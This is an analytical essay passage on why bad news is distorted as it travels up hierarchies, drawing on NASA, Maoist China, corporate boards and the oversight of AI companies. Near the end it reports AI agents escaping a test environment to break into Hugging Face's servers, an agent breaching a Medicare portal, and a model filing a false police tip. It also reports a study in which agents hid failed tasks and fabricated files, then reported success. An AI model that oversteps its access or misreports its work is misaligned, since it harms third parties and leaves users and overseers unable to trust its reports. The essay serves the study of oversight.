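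Fear of superiors is easier to see here than in the Challenger case. Rodney Rocha, an engineer on the team assessing the damage, wrote an email calling the refusal to seek pictures wrong and close to irresponsible. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. Other team members told investigators they expected ridicule from peers and managers if they pressed the point. CBS News reported that Ham said no engineer had approached her about the pictures, and that Rocha later regretted staying quiet.

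But Ham did receive some blunt news. When she asked a senior colleague by email whether NASA could say that lost foam would never endanger a shuttle, his reply began with "NO" and explained how such damage could destroy the vehicle. She also heard from an expert on the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, who expected only minor repairs, and managers didn't look for a second opinion. The engineers said in a briefing that their analysis of the damage was uncertain, but a manager's short spoken summary for Ham's team omitted the uncertainty. Such details can be lost when someone shortens a message, even without any wish to please a superior.

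The investigators found many parallels with Challenger, including managers who made engineers prove that a flight was dangerous. Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that drew those parallels, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so they aren't independent support for her argument.

### Why inquiries can't measure the effect of power

Inquiries begin with a disaster, so they provide little evidence of how often managers heed warnings. Suppose engineers object before 50 launches. Managers heed 40 of the objections and overrule ten, and one of those ten flights ends in disaster. An inquiry examines that flight and finds that managers overruled the engineers, although they listened in four cases out of five. The organisation might still be too reckless, but nobody could work out from the inquiry how often its managers listened.

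Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators know which memo mattered, whereas a manager in January 1986 had to pick it out from warnings about thousands of other components. Witnesses also knew the outcome, which made it easy for several senior officials to testify that they would have objected or stopped the launch if they had known about Thiokol's concerns.

Testing whether reports get worse as the power gap grows would require finding organisations with equally steep hierarchies in which similar warnings reached the top, and then comparing the managers' powers. Neither inquiry made this comparison. NASA's past offers a partial one. In 1988, debris hit the shuttle Atlantis during launch, and controllers asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera the next day. The concern got through in the same agency, but the extent of the damage still surprised engineers after landing.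 Both disasters support the claim that the effect exists, Columbia more clearly than Challenger. They don't show that the same people would have been franker with equals or with managers who had less power.

### Harvest reports in the Great Leap Forward

Dictators should provide a harsher test, because they can imprison or kill the people who report to them. In *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), the economist Ronald Wintrobe argued that the more power rulers have over their subjects, the less they can know about what those subjects really think. He called this the dictator's dilemma, and it is very close to the claim that bad news travels upward less truthfully as the power gap grows.

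False statistics from a dictatorship support the SNAFU principle only if somebody higher up believed them. A provincial official who inflates a harvest figure for the capital misleads a superior. A government that knows the true harvest and publishes a better figure deceives its citizens, who have less power than it does. If anything, the government's lie counts against the principle's claim about direction, because it shows that people also lie to those with less power.

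During China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country rapidly, officials greatly exaggerated harvests to their superiors. They reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958. The government cut the figure to 250 million the following year, and Chinese statisticians later settled on about 200 million. One county in Guangxi claimed 65 tonnes of rice from a plot of a fifteenth of a hectare, hundreds of times the normal yield. Local officials staged such records by moving ripe plants from many fields into one.

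The state based its grain demands partly on these reports. In 1959 it took about 67 million of the 170 million tonnes harvested, or 40 per cent, up from about a quarter in 1957. Most estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from 15 to 45 million.

In April 1959 Mao wrote to officials at every level down to the village production team, telling them to report their actual harvests and ignore unrealistic targets from above. That summer the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to him. Mao dismissed Peng, and a purge of more than three million "right opportunists" followed. Two years earlier, Mao had also invited intellectuals to criticise the party and then punished hundreds of thousands of people who did. Under the expected-punishment model, an official deciding what to report in late 1959 would have given more weight to Peng's dismissal than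 to the April letter.

Some reports understated the harvest instead of exaggerating it. Villages that had to hand over grain had good reason to hide it. Early in 1959, officials in Guangdong reported finding large hidden stocks, and Mao circulated their findings. Leaders could then read a real shortage as evidence that peasants were hiding food, which made the few accurate reports of hunger less believable. The SNAFU principle doesn't account for this underreporting because it assumes that every subordinate wants to please his superiors, while these villagers displeased theirs in order to eat.

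James Kung and Shuo Chen's *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (2011) provides the best quantitative evidence on officials' motives. It compares provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternate members. Alternate members stood to gain much status and privilege from promotion to full membership, while full members had little chance of rising further. Provinces under alternate members handed over about an extra 3 per cent of their grain, and about 1.1 more people per thousand died there.

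All of these leaders answered to Mao, but he could do more for the alternates. Like Cohen's laboratory experiment on promotion, the result supports the claim that distortion grows with the power gap, but only for the power to promote. The support is indirect because Kung and Chen measured how much grain the provinces gave up, not how far their reports departed from the truth. An alternate member might have reported an honest figure and then seized more grain to show zeal.

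Lying can't explain the whole famine, either. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that famine death rates were higher in places that grew more food per person, the opposite of the usual pattern. They attribute much of this to a procurement system that set each region's quota in advance from its past production and couldn't adjust when the harvest failed. Even if Beijing had received an honest report of a bad harvest, the system might not have responded in time.

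### Chinese growth figures and promotion

Chinese officials later competed on economic growth instead of grain. Jeremy Wallace, in *Juking the Stats?* (2016), compared provinces' reported growth with their electricity use, which was harder to falsify and less important for careers. The two diverged more in years when provincial leaders changed. Superiors decide whom to promote in those years, so the timing fits career incentives better than general incompetence in statistical offices. Electricity use can also diverge from output for innocent reasons, such as the closure of a steelworks, but there is no obvious reason for such closures to coincide with changes of leadership.

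Superiors were not necessarily fooled. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, who later became prime minister, said in 2007 that his province's growth figures were "for reference only". He preferred indicators such as electricity use. Like head office in Crawford and Sobel's model, he discounted what he was told without knowing exactly how much to subtract.

The national statistics bureau faces the same difficulty with every province. Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song (2019) found that the bureau, knowing the local figures were inflated, had been cutting them by an average of about 5 per cent of national output. Until about 2008 the cuts were roughly right. After that, local exaggeration increased and the cuts didn't keep up, so official national growth between 2008 and 2016 was too high by an estimated 1.7 percentage points a year.

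False reports can also affect who becomes a superior. Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato, Xiao Yu Wang and Shuang Zhang (2019) studied mayors who had to enforce the one-child policy. Mayors who reported better results were more likely to be promoted, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers measured births from later surveys, which mayors couldn't manipulate. This is some of the evidence missing from Raemon's argument about middle managers, that organisations promote people for looking successful.

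### Measuring growth from space

Satellite data provide a check on a whole country's official growth figures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP growth with changes in the brightness of night-time lights. Brightness increases with economic activity, and a statistics office can't alter it.

The method depends on a ratio. Suppose that true growth is *β* times the growth in light, and that an autocracy multiplies its true growth by 1 + *σ* before publishing it. Then

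reported growth = *β*(1 + *σ*) × growth in light.

As a hypothetical example, if 10 per cent more light goes with 3 per cent more reported output in democracies and 4.05 per cent more in autocracies, *σ* is 0.35. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. At that rate, an autocracy that reports growth of 6 per cent a year would really be growing at about 4.4 per cent, and after 20 years its reported output would be about a third larger than its actual output.

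Martinez found the same gap after allowing for many differences between countries. This makes it less likely that the gap arises because autocracies produce less light for each unit of output, perhaps by building more factories and fewer shopping streets. The timing is stronger evidence of exaggeration, because a country's reasons for exaggerating change faster than its mix of factories and shops. An early draft of *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017) reported a larger gap in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country became ineligible for foreign aid.

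The size of the estimate is less secure than its direction. John Gibson and colleagues (2021) have criticised economists for relying on the older satellites, whose images blur light across neighbouring areas and can't record differences between very bright places. Random error in the readings would also weaken the measured link between light and output. If that error matters more in rich democracies, where light changes little from year to year, part of the gap could appear without any lying. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin (2020) also used night lights, but argued that official figures may have understated growth in China, the most important autocracy.

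Democracies manipulate statistics too. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* mentions Greek debt figures in 2009 and Argentine inflation in 2014. Martinez told VOA (2022) that democracies have newspapers, opposition politicians and freedom-of-information requests to check the numbers, and that these checks largely disappear under undemocratic governments.

His explanation concerns governments that mislead outsiders. A ruler who exaggerates before an election is trying to influence voters, and one who exaggerates after losing aid may be trying to attract investors or may no longer gain from looking poor. Some of the exaggeration probably begins with local officials who deceive the ruler, but national totals can't show how much. The 35 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence for the SNAFU principle.

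The Soviet census of 1937 shows why the size of the power gap needs to be separated from the punishment of bad news. Census officials counted about 162 million people, at least six million fewer than Stalin had claimed three years earlier, partly because of famine. They reported the unwelcome number to their superiors, although few rulers have had more power over the people reporting to them. The government suppressed the results and executed the officials in charge. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* cites this as an extreme case of punishment for unsatisfactory findings. The next census, in 1939, gave a total of about 170 million, which demographers consider inflated. Stalin was extremely powerful before both censuses, but by the second, statisticians had seen officials executed after reporting a number he didn't want.

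### How rulers try to find out

Many rulers have tried to get round this problem, some by having several agencies report separately so that each fears exposure by the others. Stalin had both military and political intelligence services, and in the spring of 1941 both had sources warning of a German invasion. But he was convinced that Hitler wouldn't attack yet. The head of military intelligence labelled many of the warnings as doubtful or as British disinformation, and when the political service passed on a warning from inside the German air force that June, Stalin replied with an obscenity about the source. Rival agencies can't expose each other's errors if they are all guessing what the same man wants to hear. Labelling the warnings this way also fits Prendergast's yes-men, who match their reports to the boss's beliefs.

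Leaders can learn the truth by inspecting in person, though often late. In 1961, when famine had already been killing people for two years, Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, spent 44 days in the Hunan countryside, including his home village. Local officials tried to stop villagers from talking to him, but he learned enough to conclude that policy was more to blame than the weather. The trip helped persuade the leadership to retreat from the communes.

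Citizens who petition a government have less reason to flatter it than its officials do. Martin Dimitrov (2014) showed that communist Bulgaria's leaders treated citizens' complaints as a measure of public opinion and analysed them systematically. Complaints reveal most when people expect an answer, so a fall in their number could mean either that life had improved or that people had given up. China's central government for years ranked localities by how many of their residents took petitions to Beijing. Some local governments responded by intercepting and detaining petitioners on their way there, which improved the ranking but left the complaints unresolved.

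Staff who collect complaints are subordinates too, and they can also withhold bad news from their superiors. *Concealing Corruption* (2018), by Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen, compares internal reports that a Chinese monitoring agency sent to higher officials with the public complaints the reports were supposed to summarise. The agency systematically left out allegations of corruption against lower-level officials and their associates, but it rarely falsified anything. Because the original complaints were online, Pan and Chen could measure omission, which surveys and archives usually don't show. The omissions look more like an attempt to protect allies than a sign of fear of the person receiving the report.

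Some autocrats also tolerate criticism of local officials while suppressing threats to themselves. Peter Lorentzen (2014) modelled this as a trade-off in which a government lets journalists expose corruption among lower officials, but tightens censorship when discontent is high enough for bad news to cause unrest. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017) examined 13.2 billion posts on the Chinese social network Weibo and found millions about protests and even more accusing officials of corruption. The accusations helped to predict which officials would later face charges. A government that reads such posts can therefore learn what its own officials might not report, although the study doesn't show how much the Chinese government used them.

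The clearest success came from removing officials from the reporting process. Until the 2010s, Chinese cities measured their own air pollution and reported the figures to a government that judged them partly on the results. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu (2022) found that when a city switched to automatic monitors that sent readings directly to the central government, its reported level of one major pollutant immediately rose by 35 per cent and stayed higher.

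Switching on a pollution monitor reduced mayors' opportunity to hide pollution but left Beijing's power over them unchanged. Upward distortion can therefore fall sharply without the power gap narrowing. The monitors didn't make officials more honest, and some looked for new ways to cheat. In Xi'an, environmental staff stuffed cotton gauze into the sampling equipment at monitoring stations to lower the readings, and a court convicted them in 2017.

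## Boards, regulators and the oversight of AI companies

A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive and a regulator can fine a company, but both get most of their facts from the people they oversee. Directors usually have jobs elsewhere, meet a few times a year and read papers that the chief executive's staff prepare. Inspectors visit for a day or two. If power makes subordinates less truthful, boards and regulators should be among the worst-informed superiors.

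In an AI company, bad news has to travel from staff to the company's leaders, and from the company to outside overseers such as regulators, police forces and independent evaluators. The first step can fail if an engineer keeps quiet because she fears for her job. The second can fail even if every engineer is candid, because lawyers and executives decide what the company discloses.

### What a chief executive tells a strict board

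*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) starts from a board's two jobs, advising the chief executive and monitoring him. The board does both better when it knows more about the company. A chief executive who shares what he knows therefore gets better advice, but he also makes it easier for the board to see that it would prefer a different project and to impose that project on him.

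In the version that Adams and Ferreira circulated in 2005, the board's advice works like the cheap talk between the regional manager and head office, except that the superior is now the one giving the advice. The chief executive wants a project that differs by *g* from the one that is best for shareholders. The board therefore shades its advice, and he learns only roughly which project is best. Let *σ*² be his expected squared error after that advice. Without it, the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. Let *v* be the value he places on staying in control and *I* the board's independence, from 0 to 1. More independent directors are more willing to overrule him. He shares his information only if

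1/12 − *σ*² ≥ *Iσ*²(*v* − *σ*²).

The left side is what he gains from better advice. On the right, *Iσ*² is the extra chance that an informed board will overrule him, and the bracket is roughly what he loses if it does.

With a bias of 0.1, *σ*² is 0.0308, as in the earlier table. If *v* is 3, the chief executive tells everything to a board whose independence is below about 0.57, and nothing to a more independent one. Doubling *v* lowers the cut-off to 0.29, and if *v* is halved, he tells any board everything. The sizes are only illustrative. At the 0.57 cut-off, sharing raises his chance of being overruled by less than 2 percentage points, and he minds only because he values control in this example at 36 times the worst possible squared error.

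In Adams and Ferreira's model, each chief executive tells the board everything up to some level of board strictness and nothing above it. That level depends on *v*, so average candour across many chief executives declines gradually as boards get stricter. This supports the claim that candour falls by degrees as the power gap grows, but only for a board's willingness to overrule, not for its power to punish, because the chief executive in the model never fears for his job. Adams and Ferreira also assume that the board doesn't punish him for staying silent, because directors may not know whether he had anything to tell them. A board with its own sources of information could punish concealment, and might then hear more as it became stricter.

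Their own remedies leave the chief executive's incentives to conceal alone or remove the conflict altogether. Shareholders can choose a friendlier board, or they can separate the two jobs, as in countries where a supervisory board monitors the managers and a different board runs the company. The chief executive can then seek advice from people who can't overrule him. (NASA's role in collecting pilots' reports follows the same logic.)

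Adams and Ferreira thought it would be difficult to test directly how much managers tell their boards, so most researchers have studied the consequences. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) examined boards where most independent directors sat on at least two of the main monitoring committees. Those boards held chief executives to account more firmly, but their companies made worse acquisitions and innovated less. This fits the model, though directors with so much committee work may have had less time to think about strategy. In survey data, directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors reported taking less part in boardroom discussion than those whose chief executive often asked for advice.

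Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, studied what happened after US rules in the early 2000s forced many companies to appoint more outside directors. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and worsened where they couldn't. Outside directors evidently need facts from insiders, but a complicated business can leave them ignorant even if its managers hide nothing.

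The most direct evidence comes from directors' share dealings, and it is less favourable to the model. *What Do Independent Directors Know?* (Ravina and Sapienza, 2010) found that independent directors made large profits when they bought their own company's shares, often nearly as large as those of its executives. They also beat the market when they sold before the company had to correct its accounts, so at least some of them knew about bad news. The gap between directors' and executives' profits was wider in companies with weak governance, whereas it should have been wider in those with strong governance if strict boards heard much less. Audit committee members, who deal directly with the auditors, made more than other independent directors, which fits the idea that a separate source of facts helps.

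### Confessing to a regulator

A company deciding whether to report its own violation faces the same choice as the programmer in the expected-punishment model. Suppose a chemical company discovers a leak that the regulator has a 30 per cent chance of finding. The fine is $10 million if the company reports the leak and $20 million if the regulator finds it first. Hiding the leak costs $6 million on average, which is less than the fine for reporting it, so the company keeps quiet. Doubling both fines only widens the difference. If the regulator instead waives three-quarters of the fine for companies that come forward, reporting costs $2.5 million and the company reports the leak.

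The US Environmental Protection Agency has offered a bargain like this since 1995. It waives most or all of the punitive part of the penalty for companies that find a violation themselves, report it promptly and fix it. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report violations if the agency gave them immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed, and also if they had recently faced an inspection or another enforcement measure.

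The second finding, that facilities under more pressure from the regulator disclosed more, goes against the simplest form of the graded claim. An inspection makes a company expect the regulator to find its other violations too, which raises *q*, the chance that concealment fails. Immunity lowers the penalty for speaking. Companies seem to respond to both, and a regulator that offered immunity but never inspected would give them little reason to use it.

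*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy tended to be minor compared with those the agency discovered, and many concerned paperwork. If we judge candor by the number of disclosures, a company that reports late forms but hides a leak will look candid. But *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that had disclosed violations went on to have fewer accidental toxic releases.

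In 1993 the US Department of Justice began guaranteeing immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess before an investigation, so each member had to worry that another would confess first. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found that discoveries of cartels rose around the time of the change and then fell below their earlier level, which suggests that companies formed fewer of them. Most of an AI company's mistakes involve no partner that could confess, but employees could report them, and sometimes victims have their own records.

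### OpenAI's board and Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Helen Toner, one of the directors, gave examples on *The TED AI Show* in 2024. She said the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

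The ChatGPT launch is the weakest evidence of concealment, because the company released it as a research preview and few people inside expected it to become so popular. Someone may have thought it too minor to mention to the board. False information about safety processes would be more serious, because a part-time director can't easily check it. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI. According to the company's summary, the firm attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, and found that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal.

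Even if Toner is right about everything, fear of a powerful board is a poor explanation. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but when it did, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Fortune (2024) reported that three directors focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats. Altman's power over the board turned out to be at least as great as its power over him, so the power gap was small or even reversed. If distortion grows with the power gap, there should have been little of it in this case. The desire to avoid interference, as in Adams and Ferreira's model, is a better explanation.

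Fear is easier to find among the people who work under the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman. In a 2025 deposition, he said he had used disappearing emails because he worried that the memo would leak, and hadn't sent it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He also said he had waited until most of the directors weren't obviously friendly with Altman. Adams and Ferreira's model leaves this out, because its board hears only from the chief executive. A more independent board may hear less from him and more from people who are afraid of him, so it could end up better or worse informed.

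### Staff who talk to outsiders

In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published a letter, reprinted by VentureBeat, asking for a right to warn the public. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI*. OpenAI had also asked staff to sign agreements under which they could lose valuable shares for criticizing the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told Fortune of a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of advanced AI, but he was referring to what staff could publish, not what they told their bosses.

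In *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, Woo and Palazzolo reported that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher that year. Aschenbrenner said he had earlier angered managers by sharing with board members a memo about weak security. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarised his account but warned that it was only one side. OpenAI later denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

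The dispute of October 2026 grew out of a more serious incident. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its records. Around the start of October, it dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had worked on its own investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in separate posts and in a letter to the company's safety bodies (*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

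| Employee | Reason the employee was told | Employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak, technical contact for METR | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave him no details |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He shared no company secrets and checked with his managers |
| Jasmine Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

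OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", it said in a statement quoted by Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said that each researcher had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. Forlini (2026) noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company had not disclosed its specific reasons. METR declined to comment.

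These statements don't settle whether OpenAI enforced confidentiality in an investigation full of sensitive material, as it says, or punished people for being open with an overseer, as the researchers say. If OpenAI is right, legal caution explains the case. Either way, the case isn't an example of the three distorting what they told their superiors. Balesni said he had coordinated his outside work with directors and senior executives, so the company's leaders knew a good deal about what he thought.

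The effect on the remaining staff may depend little on who is right. Korbak and colleagues say that nobody had settled the rules for such an investigation when Korbak was working on it. An engineer who sees colleagues leave for reasons she doesn't understand may decide that speaking frankly to an evaluator is riskier than she had thought, and that belief can be enough to silence her. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing exactly what staff may tell evaluators, which is one of the letter's requests.

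So far the evidence of such a chill is second-hand. The letter reports that former colleagues are afraid, and its writers have an interest in the dispute. It also says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition last summer to slow development of the most advanced AI, which shows that many were willing to disagree openly with their industry then. A similar petition now might show whether that has changed.

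### Late news for governments and police

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't hear about it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The following month, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, 2026).

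A delay like this has two parts:

total delay = time until the company notices + time until it tells anyone.

Only the delay after discovery can be upward distortion, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. If OpenAI found the Medicare breach in early September and told Australia a few days later, it was slow to detect the breach but quick to report it. If it found the breach in June, it kept quiet for most of the summer. The three-month gap fits both cases, so it can't show whether OpenAI was honest unless the date of discovery is also known.

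Slow detection probably accounts for much of the Australian delay. NPR reported that OpenAI had been reviewing its agents' past activity over several months and notifying the organisations affected. A company reviewing old records will keep finding incidents long after they happened. An agent can work for hours without a person watching, and if staff read one run in 50, they will miss a single bad run 98 per cent of the time. Legal caution may also have contributed, since unauthorised entry to a government system could be a crime and lawyers would want to establish the facts before telling anyone. But that is a guess about motive, and ordinary checking also takes time.

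The police tip fits slow detection even better. Anthropic found the case in a wider review of unintended actions by its models and disclosed it along with several other embarrassing incidents, so it is unlikely to have concealed the tip out of fear of the Philadelphia police. The police also had the tip in their own system, marked as spam, and did not recognise what it was.

Both companies did eventually disclose the incidents, but they might not have done so unprompted. After the attack on Hugging Face, they had reason to expect outsiders to look for similar cases. Under the regulators' bargain, a company confesses more readily when it expects to be found out, so their candour in the autumn of 2026 may be weak evidence of how they would behave when discovery seemed less likely.

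### Remedies for the two channels

A remedy can make candour less dangerous, remove people between the sender and the overseer, or let the overseer find things out without asking. The main proposals do these to different degrees.

| Remedy | Status | Reduces punishment | Shortens the chain | Gives the overseer its own facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's whistleblower rules | In force since January 2026 | Yes, for some safety staff | Yes | Through staff |
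| EU whistleblower rules for the AI Act | Apply since August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Through staff |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill, introduced in May 2025 | It would | It would | Through staff |
| Duties to report incidents | In force in California and the EU | No, but they penalise silence | No | No |
| Evaluators inside companies | Voluntary, with pilots since autumn 2026 | Only slightly | Yes | Partly |

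California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects employees who handle the risk of serious incidents from retaliation by developers when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but does not list independent evaluators. The act would therefore give little protection to an employee in Korbak's position who talked to METR, although METR may understand the problem better than a state lawyer would.

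In the EU, the whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office, which supervises the makers of general-purpose models, has its own channel for anonymous reports. National laws protect the person who reports, so an engineer in San Francisco probably has less protection than one in Dublin. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill in the US would cover contractors as well as employees and stop companies from using confidentiality agreements to waive its protection. Lawmakers had been asking OpenAI about such agreements since 2024, when Warren and Trahan asked about its whistleblower protections to judge whether federal action was necessary.

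Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that fear is only part of the problem. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines frauds at large US companies. Of the identified employees who had exposed a fraud, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can win a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14 per cent elsewhere. This suggests that a reward (a larger *g*) may achieve more than protection alone, though the comparison isn't an experiment.

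Incident-reporting duties affect *M*, the penalty for hiding something. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's code of practice for the most capable models gives five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so they do little about slow detection, and a developer that doesn't look very hard can remain within the law. California's definition of a critical safety incident also centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it would probably have excluded the Medicare breach and the false tip. Neither law requires a company to tell the Australian government.

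Outside evaluators can search for problems themselves, which could speed up detection. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026 Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Several companies, including Anthropic, also signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

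Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive such access and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings. The new access goes much further than METR's previous arrangement. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during that process. An unused veto can still matter because reviewers may soften a report in advance, like the engineer in Mahzoon's model.

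OpenAI's programme is narrower. In November 2026, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has six people there for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher who said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

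That last rule weakens the channel where it would be most useful, because a frightened employee can't tell an assessor anything important without the company finding out. The assessors will therefore get their own facts about the models but hear mainly from staff OpenAI has chosen. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise.

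The agreement partly makes up for this with a term that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers can then tell a clean result from an incomplete search. They had less information after the Hugging Face attack, when Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) questioned whether OpenAI had limited the independent audit.

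Direct access to the board would help with the first channel. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. Senator Schatz's office asked whom such channels report to, which is a more useful question because a hotline that reports to the executives whom the complaints are about doesn't shorten the route to the board. California now requires large developers to let safety staff report anonymously, update them monthly on what the company has done, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly, excluding any director accused in a report.

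Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. The hotlines may not have caused this, since better-run companies may just attract more reports. Even so, a sudden rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that a company has become more dangerous, and a director who sees none for a year has good reason to ask the staff why.

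## AI agents that report to people and to other agents

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a file reader, and then reports the result. The user normally sees only the report. An agent that claims to have downloaded and summarised a document may have done neither, and few users will check, because they handed over the job to save time.

AI agents are an unusual test of the SNAFU principle because they have no salary, career or family to protect. If they hide failures anyway, upward distortion doesn't require fear. Their software can also record each action and its result, so researchers can compare a report with the information the agent had when it wrote it, which they can't do with an employee's report.

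### Broken tools and missing files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave agents routine tasks and then made them impossible to complete as asked. Let *g* be the user's goal, *τ* the record of everything the agent did and saw, and *R* its final report. A function Φ equals 1 if the evidence indicates that the agent achieved the goal, and 0 otherwise. Agentic upward deception occurs when

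Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*),

which means that the report indicates success while the record indicates failure.

The researchers ran 11 models on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law. No user threatened an agent or encouraged it to lie. GPT-5, one of the 11 models, also judged whether each answer disclosed the problem.

| Obstacle | Average share of tasks with an undisclosed failure | Lowest | Highest |
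|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file opens but lacks the answer | 76.4% | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (Kimi-k2) |
| The file won't open, but a similar one sits beside it | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| There is no download tool | 72.0% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| The file doesn't exist online | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

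The third row counts only agents that answered from the similar file without saying so. In the most serious cases, agents wrote a document themselves, saved it under the name the user had asked for, and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. They did this in 22 per cent of the tasks with no download tool and 45 per cent of those where the file didn't exist. These figures exclude cases where the answer or the file gave any hint that the contents were invented.

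Each type of obstacle had about 40 tasks, so a single model's rate can be off by up to 15 percentage points either way. Small differences between models could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-4.1 and Kimi-k2 is too large for that.

Agents left failures unreported partly because of how users phrased their requests. Many of the file-reading tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no obvious place to mention a broken tool. Removing that requirement for three of the models with the most undisclosed failures lowered the rate from 87.5 to 47.5 per cent for one, from 95 to 72.5 per cent for another, and from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent for GLM-4.5. Users are therefore more likely to hear about failures if the answer format leaves room to report them.

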